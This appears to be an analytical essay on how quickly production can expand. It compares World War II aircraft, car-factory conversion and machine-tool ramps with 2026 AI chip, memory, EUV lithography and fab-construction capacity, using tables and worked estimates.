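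The plan's timing casts doubt on many historians' view that it rescued war production. Officials announced it in November 1942, but finding enough people to run it took months. It went into partial operation on April 1, 1943, and full operation on July 1 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Landon-Lane and Rockoff calculate that munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak by July. They tested the monthly series for changes in trend and found that output generally accelerated in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition output accelerated again in February 1943, before the plan began operating.

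By late 1943, metal was also no longer very scarce. In the last quarter, agencies allotted contractors 331 million of the 345 million pounds of copper available. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the earlier delay came mostly from the time it takes to build plants. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush, with generous government contracts drawing in companies and workers.

Their evidence is strong against the claim that the plan caused the surge, but weaker against the claim that it helped at all. Annual totals rose by almost 80% in 1943, and rationing may have kept some programs from running short once output was high. They treat the roughly 12% rise in shipyard labor productivity between July 1943 and that year's peak as an upper limit on the plan's contribution there. Their tests also provide little evidence about the program cuts of late 1942, which may have improved the mix of weapons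 without raising the total.

### Where to start the clock

The measured wait for American aircraft changes by years with the choice of starting date.

| Starting point | Months to half of peak | Months to peak |
|---|---|---|
| First large British order, June 1938 | 53 | 69 |
| Roosevelt's call, May 1940 | 30 | 46 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 11 | 27 |

Each start date is defensible for a different question. Counting from 1938 measures how long a small peacetime industry took to become a very large one. Counting from May 1940 measures the response to a government decision to expand, although foreign orders had already given the industry a head start. Counting from Pearl Harbor measures what happened after the United States entered the war, when many plants were already built or under construction.

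The last date is the easiest to misuse, because much of the growth in 1942 came from plants that the government had ordered in 1940 and 1941. Munitions output accelerated in January 1942, but a new aircraft plant could not have gone from approval to volume production in a few weeks. Output reached half of its peak 11 months after Pearl Harbor, but the preparation had taken at least two and a half years. A forecaster who counts only the 11 months may conclude that an emergency can produce such growth in under a year.

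For AI compute as a whole, the closest match is the aircraft industry around the time of Pearl Harbor. Large private orders for AI chips began in late 2022, so at the end of 2026 the industry is about four years into its expansion, as aircraft makers were in mid-1942. Its spending as a share of GDP is also approaching that of aircraft production in 1942. A forecast of total AI compute can therefore start from an industry that already has many projects under way.

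A forecast of what a new government program would add should exclude output from chip plants and data centers already under construction, because they would open without the program. The added output would therefore start later. Any of it that required another new plant would face a wait closer to the one that began in May 1940. Having contracts and financing ready in advance could shorten that wait, but in 1940 they accounted for only about five months of it.

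## Converting civilian factories

Converting an existing plant from a civilian product to an urgently needed one can raise output before any new plant opens. The most famous case began in February 1942, when the United States stopped making civilian cars so that its auto industry could make weapons.

The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942) is the transcript of a conference at which officials briefed trade editors on converting civilian factories to war production. Philip Reed, who ran the board's industry branches, said that any further new plants would add very little compared with what the war required, so the country had to use its existing machines. But he warned that "by and large, the tools aren't adapted for the work."

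Car makers still took on much of the war work. In mid-1942 TIME reported that they had agreed to build 75% of the country's aircraft engines, 40% of its tanks and more than a third of its machine guns. Within months, according to EBSCO, companies such as General Motors were getting 90% of their business from the government. By the end of the war, the car industry had made roughly 450,000 of the 802,000 American aircraft engines, or about 56%.

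### Ford's aircraft-engine plant

Much of this "conversion" was new construction. In August 1940 Edsel Ford and Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visited the engine maker Pratt & Whitney in Connecticut. TIME reported that Sorensen then broke ground for an $11 million engine plant before Ford had a contract. The company built the plant at the Rouge, its huge car complex near Detroit, and left one end open because Henry Ford thought the government's target was too low, according to TIME's *Battle of Detroit*.

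Only about 10% of the tools Ford needed were already at the Rouge. The company's engineers had at first thought the job looked easy, but the Pratt & Whitney engine took much more machining and checking than a car engine. It produced 2,000 horsepower, compared with about 85 for a 1930s Ford V8, and had to be far lighter for its power. The connecting rod of another aircraft engine, the Allison, took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's (Geschelin 1942, *CONVERSION for WAR*). About a fifth of the workers at one Ford aircraft-engine plant were inspectors.

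The Henry Ford's *Pratt & Whitney Aircraft Engine Components, August 1943* reports that Ford was making more than 2,400 engines a month by August 1944, four years after the visit to Connecticut. Ford built nearly 58,000 by the end of the war.

### New plants with familiar names

Other car makers did much the same. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, reports that Buick and Studebaker expanded plants or built new ones to make engines under license, and that Chevrolet agreed to build two plants. Dodge's engine plant in Chicago cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the whole American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State*, lists the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago as new construction.

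The 56% figure therefore describes who ran the engine plants and is weak evidence of how many car factories switched products. A forecaster who treats it as the output gained by converting factories will overestimate how much conversion can produce and how quickly. Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet had all agreed before Pearl Harbor to make engines, so work on their plants began before car production ended.

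People argued bitterly at the time about whether the car industry could have converted earlier. In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers union published a plan to build 500 planes a day with the industry's spare capacity. In the transcript *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors (not the Charles E. Wilson who later chaired the Aircraft Production Board), replied that the plan overstated the spare capacity and that very few of the industry's heavy presses could make wings or fuselages. He had an obvious interest in defending his company's pace, but Ford's experience with engines supports his claim about the machines. The official history blames the slow start partly on car makers' reluctance to convert and partly on aircraft makers, who didn't want new competitors.

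Conversion worked better when the new product was close to the old one, as with trucks, or when a plant made simple parts. James Knowlson, a board official who had run a factory in Chicago, said his company switched to making fuses and lost a good deal of money on them before breaking even. When it took on small engine parts for Packard, it found 64 subcontractors within three weeks. General Motors had a larger success, building 7,546 Avenger torpedo bombers, largely in former car plants.

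The car industry's people and suppliers carried over to war production better than its machines. Geschelin considered production know-how the industry's major contribution. Car companies knew how to divide a job into steps, design a special tool for each one and schedule thousands of parts. Ford's shops could make some of the machine tools that Pratt & Whitney had to buy. *The Production Record* notes that aircraft makers struggled to find subcontractors in 1940 and 1941, because many of the firms best suited to the work had valuable ties to the car industry. Those firms became available once car production stopped.

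### From phone chips to AI chips

A chip fab can keep almost all its machines when it switches products. A fab running TSMC's 3-nanometer process can make phone processors or AI processors with the same equipment. The main change is the set of masks, the templates that carry the circuit patterns. A wafer takes roughly three to four months to pass through the fab, and the finished AI chip sells about ten weeks later, so a switch could raise sales within about half a year, far sooner than building a new fab would.

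Chip production is already shifting from phones and PCs to AI. Phone and PC chips used to take up most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity, according to Beebom. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. The 12% share that Epoch AI gave for 2025 looks much lower because it covered advanced wafers in general and only four chip designers.

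AI chips are partly filling lines that phone makers had planned to leave. Some phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process, whose capacity TrendForce expected to grow from 30,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 100,000 at the end of 2026. But AI chips will compete for that process too. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple will take less than half of the 2-nanometer output, down from nearly all of the output when 3 nanometers was the leading edge.

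TSMC is also reusing older factories, which is closer to what Ford did. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC plans to wind down production at two old fabs that use smaller wafers and use the space for leading-edge work. TSMC has also turned a former display factory into a packaging plant. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) projects that the plant will pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. Most of the old equipment is useless for this work. The buildings are still valuable because, according to Chiam and colleagues, a shortage of cleanroom space is what keeps TSMC from adding 3-nanometer capacity faster.

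### From ordinary memory to HBM

HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips, is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026), although HBM then needs extra equipment for stacking.

A gigabyte of HBM uses more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because the dies are larger and some fail during stacking. Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at about three, rising to nearly four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. TrendForce (2025) puts it at four. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

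TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of production at the three largest memory makers.

| End of year | Share of DRAM wafers | Share of DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% |

These shares imply a ratio of 2.5 to 2.9, slightly lower than the other estimates. They also leave very little growth for other buyers. If total DRAM capacity grows by 10% to 15% a year, as TrendForce estimated in 2025, HBM will absorb nearly all the wafers added in 2027.

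### The memory shortage of 2026

In February 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter alone (I-Connect007, *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*). By the third quarter, according to the research firm Counterpoint, DRAM revenue had reached nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year before, while shipments had grown by only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). These figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times what it had been a year before.

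Buyers paid four and a half times as much and got 4% more memory, which is unusually direct evidence of how much money can raise chip output within a year. Memory makers could switch production between products but had little room to increase the total. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* reports that most of their 2026 spending was going into HBM equipment and newer processes, with major new fabs due in 2027 and 2028.

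Price increases have since slowed. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts for the four quarters of 2027, which compound to a further rise of 8% to 31%.

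The supply outlook is less clear. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with such modest price forecasts, and the figure may reflect deliveries to some customers more than fab output. TechInsights, in *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026), expects the shortage to last until late in the decade.

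High prices are now shifting some production away from consumer goods, as the ban on cars did in 1942. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that phone production keeps shrinking and that the supply of PC memory may fall in 2027 as makers move capacity to servers. But prices don't always favor HBM, the memory used in AI processors. HBM contracts fix prices for a year while prices of ordinary memory have risen, so since the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of server memory has earned its maker more than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce expects HBM buyers to pay several times as much in 2027.

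Higher prices also make spending a less reliable measure of growth. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies would raise capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of that spending would rise from 47% to 68%. By those figures, their spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

### The one-time gain

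Suppose a government reserved every suitable wafer for AI. If AI already has a share *s* of a production line, then

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ *s*.

With AI chips taking 60% of 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, converting the rest to AI would raise output of these chips about 1.7-fold. Total AI chip output would grow by at most that much, because many of the AI chips sold in 2026, including Nvidia's Blackwell, are made on an older process.

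Counting chips gives a similar answer. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometer process in 2026, and that a quarter of these could supply about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. All of them could supply 6 million, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year it would add about 33 million in 2026. Taking every phone wafer would raise that by roughly 40%. Also taking the wafers used for PC processors and other chips made on the same lines could bring the increase closer to 70%.

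The extra processors would also need HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that cutting shipments of consumer devices by 25% would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM, and that ending them would free about 3.2 times that demand. But each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, so even ending the shipments would increase the supply of HBM only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. That looks like enough for the processors, with little to spare. AI servers also need ordinary memory, and Nvidia's next racks carry three times as much of it per central processor as the previous generation.

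Giving up new phones, PCs and other consumer electronics would thus yield about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many AI chips. That equals four to seven months of growth in AI compute at the current rate. This estimate also assumes that packaging could keep up, but *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that packaging capacity was still short.

Converting production lines to AI chips gives a one-time gain, because AI's share of a line can't exceed 100%. Once all lines are fully converted, AI chip output can grow only as fast as the industry adds wafers or gets more from each one. Market demand is also producing part of this gain without a government program. If AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers rises from 60% to 86% in 2027, as forecast, the same number of wafers will yield 1.4 times as much AI output. A government program that then converted the rest would add only another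 16%.

Some of the recent growth in AI chip production also came from conversion. Borecraft cites a projection that wafer shipments for AI processors will rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. Part of that increase came from wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs. Projecting the same growth rate into the late 2020s assumes that chip makers can keep diverting such wafers or will build new fabs much faster than before.

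## Machine tools then, chip-making equipment now

Processing more wafers takes more machines. The makers of those machines can hold back a whole ramp, because they have to expand before their customers can. In 1940 a company that built lathes also needed lathes to build them, and it competed for skilled machinists with the aircraft plants it supplied.

Orders for production machines also swing much more than output of the final product:

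machines ordered per year = machines needed for growth + replacements.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 machines and replaces 50 a year. To double its capacity within a year, it has to order 1,050, 21 times the usual number. If it then stays at its new size, it needs only 100 replacements a year, and orders fall by 90%. A machine maker that expands enough to meet the peak will soon have a mostly idle factory, so it has good reason to expand slowly.

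### Machine-tool output, 1938 to 1944

American makers of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, went through this cycle in about six years. The 1938 figure below comes from *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a reprinted survey of the industry. The 1940 and 1941 figures come from the builders' trade association, quoted in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*. The other figures are approximate.

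| Year | US machine-tool output ($ million) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 145 | – |
| 1939 | about 200 | 1.4 |
| 1940 | 450 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 775 | 1.7 |
| 1942 | about 1,300 | 1.7 |
| 1943 | about 1,200 | 0.9 |
| 1944 | about 500 | 0.4 |

Machine tool output grew by an average factor of about 1.7 a year from 1938 to 1942. It then fell by more than half in 1944, while the weight of aircraft produced was still growing. American Machinist, the industry's trade magazine, also dates the peak to 1942, by which time most war plants had their tools.

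Official figures for the war years don't support the 50-fold rise in machine-tool output that some accounts report. In December 1942 the War Production Board announced that output was 15 times that of 1939, according to Wairarapa Times-Age's *MACHINE TOOLS* (1942). Even that looks high, because the board also said that builders had just over $1 billion of unfilled orders, or nine months' work. This implies output of about $110 million to $120 million a month, only about seven times the 1939 average. The board may have compared output with a slow month in 1939, or counted something other than value.

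Machine tool output may have risen about 50-fold by 1942 if measured from the bottom of the Depression. FRED's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States* shows that shipments fell 87% from 1929 to 1932. If they were worth about $185 million in 1929, they were worth about $25 million in 1932, and output in 1942 was about 52 times that. But much of that growth was recovery, because the industry had been far larger in 1929 than in 1932. Wartime shortages also raised prices, so the number of machines probably grew less than their dollar value.

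### Backlogs, shifts and outside builders

Machine tools affected the supply of weapons only after a long delay. Time magazine reported in early 1942 that most of the weapons then in use had been made six months earlier, in plants that opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. By the same reckoning, tools built in 1942 would produce weapons that reached the front in late 1943 or 1944. A forecaster estimating how many chips fabs can make in 2028 should therefore look at the tools chip makers are ordering now.

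Mason Britton, a former publisher of American Machinist who worked out a priority system for tools, found that officials knew the country needed new plants but generally didn't realize the buildings would be worthless without machine tools. Once they did, the officials running each program wanted their tools first, and priority ratings for machine tools inflated just as those for steel and copper did.

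In April 1941 President Roosevelt called for toolmakers to work around the clock, seven days a week. Donald Nelson, who later ran the War Production Board, recalled in a memoir quoted by Rosenblatt that the bottleneck eased somewhat but "always remained narrow". Nelson blamed a shortage of craftsmen, who lived in only a few parts of the country. Adding shifts required more machinists, and a good machinist took years to train.

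The government also reduced the toolmakers' risk. Its Defense Plant Corporation placed "pool orders" for standard machines before it knew which factories would use them, so toolmakers could start work without waiting for a customer.

Companies from outside the industry also built machine tools. A General Motors plant built planers, which cut flat surfaces on large parts, from an established maker's designs and patterns. Former makers of printing presses and hoists built other types. According to the 1941 survey, toolmakers employed about 20,000 people in 1938 and 100,000 in 1941. Output per worker, in dollars, was almost the same in both years, so the fivefold growth in output came almost entirely from hiring.

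A manufacturer that couldn't get a versatile machine could sometimes use a simpler one, set up for a single operation. It is hard to say how much this helped, but only 2.6% of machine tools in the industry's 1945 inventory were in the leftover category where most custom machines would belong. Turret lathes were much more common. Once a skilled worker had set the tools on one, a less skilled worker could run it by moving levers. The number of turret lathes in American metalworking plants roughly doubled from 1940 to 1945.

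### American and German machines

The United States outproduced Germany without having more machine tools. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) compares machine inventories that the two countries took before and during the war. Germany had about 990,000 machine tools in 1938, slightly more than the United States had at the start of 1940. At the end of the war each had about 1.5 million, and Germany had almost 50% more per worker.

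After the war, American investigators attributed this to German firms hoarding old, general-purpose machines. Ristuccia and Tooze found that German machines were on average newer in the late 1930s, and that Germany also bought a lot of mass-production equipment. There may still have been some hoarding, since by 1945 German plants had almost three times as many ordinary engine lathes per worker as American plants.

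American investment was more selective. The total number of machine tools rose by about 70% from the start of 1940 to the end of 1944, but some types increased much faster.

| Type of machine | Increase in number, 1940 to 1945 |
|---|---|
| Thread grinders | 7.8-fold |
| Honing and lapping machines | 6.7-fold |
| Precision boring machines | 6.3-fold |
| Gas welding and cutting machines | 5.6-fold |
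| Centerless grinders | 4.8-fold |
| All machine tools | 1.7-fold |

Ristuccia and Tooze suggest thinking of the fast-growing types of machine tool as bottleneck tools, without which output could not have grown so much. American metalworking output in 1944 was 3.8 times its 1929 level, with only about 40% more machines. They estimate that the added machines accounted for just 3% to 6% of that growth. This kind of accounting treats all machines as interchangeable, so it can miss a plant that has plenty of lathes but is waiting for one thread grinder.

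The same caution applies to figures for chip-making equipment as a whole. *Global semiconductor equipment sales set to hit record US$165.9B in 2026* (Hess, 2026) reports an industry forecast that sales will grow 23% this year. Sales could grow that much overall even if one type of machine were in severe shortage.

### Inside an EUV machine

The most obvious candidate for a bottleneck tool today is ASML's EUV lithography machine. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, far shorter than visible light:

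1. A generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber.
2. A powerful laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light.
3. Mirrors collect the light and direct it onto the mask for one layer of the chip.
4. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating.

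The machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum because both glass and air absorb EUV light. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. Less than 3% is left after ten mirrors, so the source has to be very powerful.

ASML depends on a few suppliers that no other company could quickly replace. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors, whose surfaces must be accurate to a fraction of a nanometer. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser for the light source, and ASML's San Diego subsidiary builds the rest of it. If Zeiss could deliver optics for only 80 machines in a year, ASML could finish no more than 80, however many lasers it had.

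### How many machines ASML can make

ASML has never had to expand EUV production very fast. The table gives approximate numbers of EUV machines sold through 2025 and, from 2026, the capacity ASML (2026) announced in July. The figures from 2026 on cover only standard "low-NA" machines. They exclude the newer High NA type, which prints finer patterns and which chip makers have only begun to use in volume production.

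| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 |
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 48 |
| 2026 | about 65 |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 |
| 2028 (under study in July) | about 110 |

Sales of chip-making equipment grew by an average of 11% a year from 2019 to 2025. The planned growth of 30% a year would be much faster, but sales would still take 32 months to double. American machine-tool makers doubled their output about every 15 months from 1938 to 1942, starting from a deep slump.

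The wait is also longer than it was in December 1942, when the machine-tool backlog was nine months. In a July call with investors, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that orders for low-NA machines already covered almost all of 2027. A chip maker ordering one that month would probably have had to wait until 2028, at least about a year and a half.

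By October, ASML expected demand to be higher than its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028, and that some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

ASML's assembly halls don't seem to be the main limit. According to Statementdog's summary of the July call, the expansion plans need no new cleanrooms. That makes the 30% increases fairly credible and suggests that going much faster depends mostly on suppliers and trained people. Adding a fourth shift at ASML, for example, would not increase the supply of mirrors from Zeiss. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, credited this year's higher output to the company's supply chain, its factories and the teams that install machines at customers' fabs.

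Chip makers can also get more from the machines they already have. ASML sells upgrades that let an installed machine process more wafers an hour, and it expects revenue from service and upgrades to grow by over 30% in 2026. An upgrade, like a second shift in 1941, adds capacity without a new machine, but neither can be repeated indefinitely.

### TSMC's doubled forecast

At the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair in September 2026, Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said the company's forecast of the equipment it needed had risen 50% in the quarter after the end of 2025 and was 90% above its end-2025 level by July (林, 2026, *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*). TSMC was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, compared with four or five at a time in the past, and still could not meet demand.

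TSMC's spending has risen much less. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that the company planned in January to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 and has since moved toward $64 billion, an increase of 15% to 20% for most of that range. In October it raised its sales forecast but left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

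The gap is probably due partly to timing, since TSMC may not receive or pay for many of the machines until 2027 or later. Toolmakers may also be unable to deliver any faster. Either way, Hou's figure describes what TSMC wants, so it doesn't show that TSMC will get nearly twice as many machines. TSMC also has a reason to talk up its needs, because it wants suppliers to expand.

EUV machines are only part of this demand. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, make machines that deposit thin films on the wafer and etch patterns into them. Tokyo Electron of Japan also makes these, along with machines that coat wafers before exposure and develop them afterward. KLA, another American company, makes machines that inspect for defects. Most steps have at least two possible suppliers, so waits are generally shorter than for EUV. But a chip maker that switches suppliers has to tune the process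 again and test the result.

These companies also have to worry about demand after the boom. Chip stocks fell sharply this fall, and in late November Hou again assured people that the growth trend had not changed, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). If AI companies merely stopped expanding, their chip purchases could hold steady while orders for new chip-making equipment collapsed, as machine-tool orders did after 1942. Guaranteed purchases, like the wartime pool orders, could relieve equipment makers of some of that risk.

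### Could another company build one?

| | US machine tools, about 1940 | EUV machines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few hundred | One |
| Typical accuracy | Hundredths to thousandths of a millimeter | About a nanometer |
| Time to train staff | Weeks or months for simple jobs, years for a skilled machinist | Months to years, usually after an engineering degree |
| Could an outside company build one? | Yes, with an established maker's designs | Not within a few years |

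The last row shows the most important difference. When the established builders could not make enough planers in 1941, General Motors could use their drawings to produce some within months. ASML's drawings would be much less useful to another company, because that company would also need the mirrors, the laser, the software and people who know how to make them work together. ASML took roughly two decades to go from early research to machines that chip makers could use in volume production. China has been trying for years to develop its own machines.

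Extra spending can therefore raise EUV output in fewer ways than it could raise machine-tool output. It can pay for overtime, upgrades and expansion at ASML and its suppliers, but it can't get other companies building EUV machines within the period most AI forecasts cover.

### How far a year's output would go

The number of EUV machines a fab needs is

machines = wafers per month × EUV exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per machine per month.

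Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and a machine handles 100 wafers an hour and is productive 75% of the time. ASML rates its newest machines at about 220 wafers an hour, but older ones are slower, and chip makers often expose each wafer for longer than ASML assumes in its rating. With 730 hours in a month, one machine makes about 55,000 exposures, so a fab producing 100,000 wafers a month needs about 37 machines, though this estimate is sensitive to the assumptions.

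| Exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Productive time | Machines for 100,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 80% | 17 |
| 20 | 100 | 75% | 37 |
| 25 | 80 | 70% | 61 |

ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026 were split almost equally between processors and memory. If the 65 machines of 2026 were split the same way, the half for processors could support about 89,000 additional wafers a month on the middle assumptions, or 1.07 million a year. Chiam and colleagues' figures for Google's TPU v7 imply about 32 H100-equivalents per wafer. If all those wafers went to AI, they would provide about 34 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what the world is on course to add in 2026. On the assumptions in the other two rows of the table, the total would be 73 million or 20 million.

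One year of ASML's output could thus support a doubling of AI chip production, if none of the new wafers went to phones or PCs and if memory and packaging kept up. Doubling that output to 130 machines would support another increase of the same size. These gains look large because AI chips still use only part of the world's EUV capacity.

Total EUV capacity grows much more slowly. ASML will have sold about 350 EUV machines from 2019 through 2026. Adding 65 in a year would raise that total by 19%, adding the 85 planned for 2027 would raise it by 24%, and adding 130 would raise it by 37%. Faster new machines and upgrades would increase capacity somewhat more. As AI takes over most advanced wafers, its wafer supply can't keep growing much faster than total EUV capacity. Even with twice as many EUV machines a year, AI wafer production would then take about two years to double.

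TSMC is already short of cleanroom space, so extra EUV machines could sit unused until new fabs are built.

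## Building and qualifying a chip fab

A large fab in the United States takes about three years from permits and design to its first wafers. Taiwanese builders can do it in under two. Reaching full output then takes another year or two. War plants were often built much faster, but construction was seldom their main source of delay, and the same is true of fabs.

### From site to full output

Building a fab involves roughly six stages:

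1. The chip maker finds a site with enough water and power and very little vibration, and gets permits.
2. Contractors put up the shell, which is the building without its equipment.
3. They fit out the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and the systems that supply pure water, gases and chemicals.
4. Technicians move in the tools, connect them and calibrate them.
5. Engineers run test wafers and adjust each step until the chips meet specification. This is process qualification.
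6. The fab starts selling wafers, then adds tools and raises its yield until it reaches full rate.

The permit range below is for large American projects, and the range for the last stage comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei. The other ranges are approximate and assume that tools arrive on time.

| Stage | Duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–18 months | Design, ordering tools |
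| Shell | 9–18 months | Making the tools, training staff |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 6–12 months | Later parts of the shell |
| Tool installation | 6–12 months | Fitting out other parts of the cleanroom |
| Process qualification | 4–8 months | Installing the remaining tools |
| Ramp to full rate | 12–24 months | Building the next fab |

The shell, cleanroom and tools alone would take 21 to 42 months if done one after another, so builders overlap them to save time. By January 2026, TSMC had even started building its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, though it had not yet chosen the fab's manufacturing process, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By April it had chosen a 3-nanometer process.

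Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs, compared building times in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. One very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. American fabs take 38 months from permitting and design to the start of wafer production, and European fabs take 34. The Taiwanese figure is one example that Blaschitz chose, so it is probably better evidence of what is possible there than of what is typical.

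Blaschitz credits Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. Taiwanese construction drawings omit half of what Western ones show, because the crews build fabs all the time and already know it. The B-24 drawings that Ford received for Willow Run had similar gaps. A government could pay for more construction workers in Texas or Ohio, but it couldn't quickly give them ten years of experience.

A big fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, or about 9,000 people working 200 hours a month for 20 months. It can hold 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or 100,000 in total.

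Permits can delay the start of construction on an American fab. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding by a presidential advisory council that permits for larger fabs can take 12 to 18 months, with the Clean Air Act as the main obstacle. The subsidies Congress passed in 2022 could have lengthened the delay, because they brought fabs under a law that can require a full environmental impact statement. Across all kinds of projects, these statements took an average of 4.5 years between 2013 and 2018. Congress exempted many subsidized fabs from that review in 2024.

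### What 635 fabs show

The best broad evidence on building times is *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers about 635 greenfield fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or a little over 22 months.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
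|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average time to build a fab in the US rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan's average was 610 days in the 1990s and 642 in the 2010s.

These averages leave out permits and other work before construction, so the full wait is longer. They also leave out expansions of existing fabs, which is how companies such as TSMC and Samsung often add capacity. The sample includes both simple fabs that make older chips and leading-edge fabs. VerWey's regional averages for fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month ranged from 655 to 731 days, so size alone doesn't seem to add much time, though a large fab isn't necessarily an advanced one.

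The sample also includes only fabs that had started production by December 2020. A badly delayed project from 2018 would not appear, so the averages for the 2010s may be too low. A fab counts as finished when production starts, which can be a year or two before it reaches full rate.

### Wei's three to five years

In April 2026 an analyst asked Wei about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build chip plants. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records his answer that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". That makes three to five years in total.

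TSMC gains if people believe this estimate, because rivals may decide not to try and customers may wait for TSMC's own capacity. But CSET's and Exyte's figures support the first half of the estimate, and neither comes from TSMC. The second half is harder to check from outside, since chip makers rarely publish the output or yield of a single fab.

In the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and ramp it up. This is the right figure for a company starting without a process, but the April estimate is more relevant to TSMC building another 3-nanometer fab.

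A rival with a working fab would still have to wait for customers, because engineers design a chip for one company's process and have to redo much of the work to move it to another company's.

### TSMC's recent fabs

| Fab | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Construction began in April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Arizona, second | Building complete by January 2026 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
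| Kumamoto, second | Construction under way by January 2026 | 2028 (planned) |
| Tainan, 3 nm | Announced by April 2026 | First half of 2027 (planned) |
| Tainan, a further 3 nm fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 (planned) |

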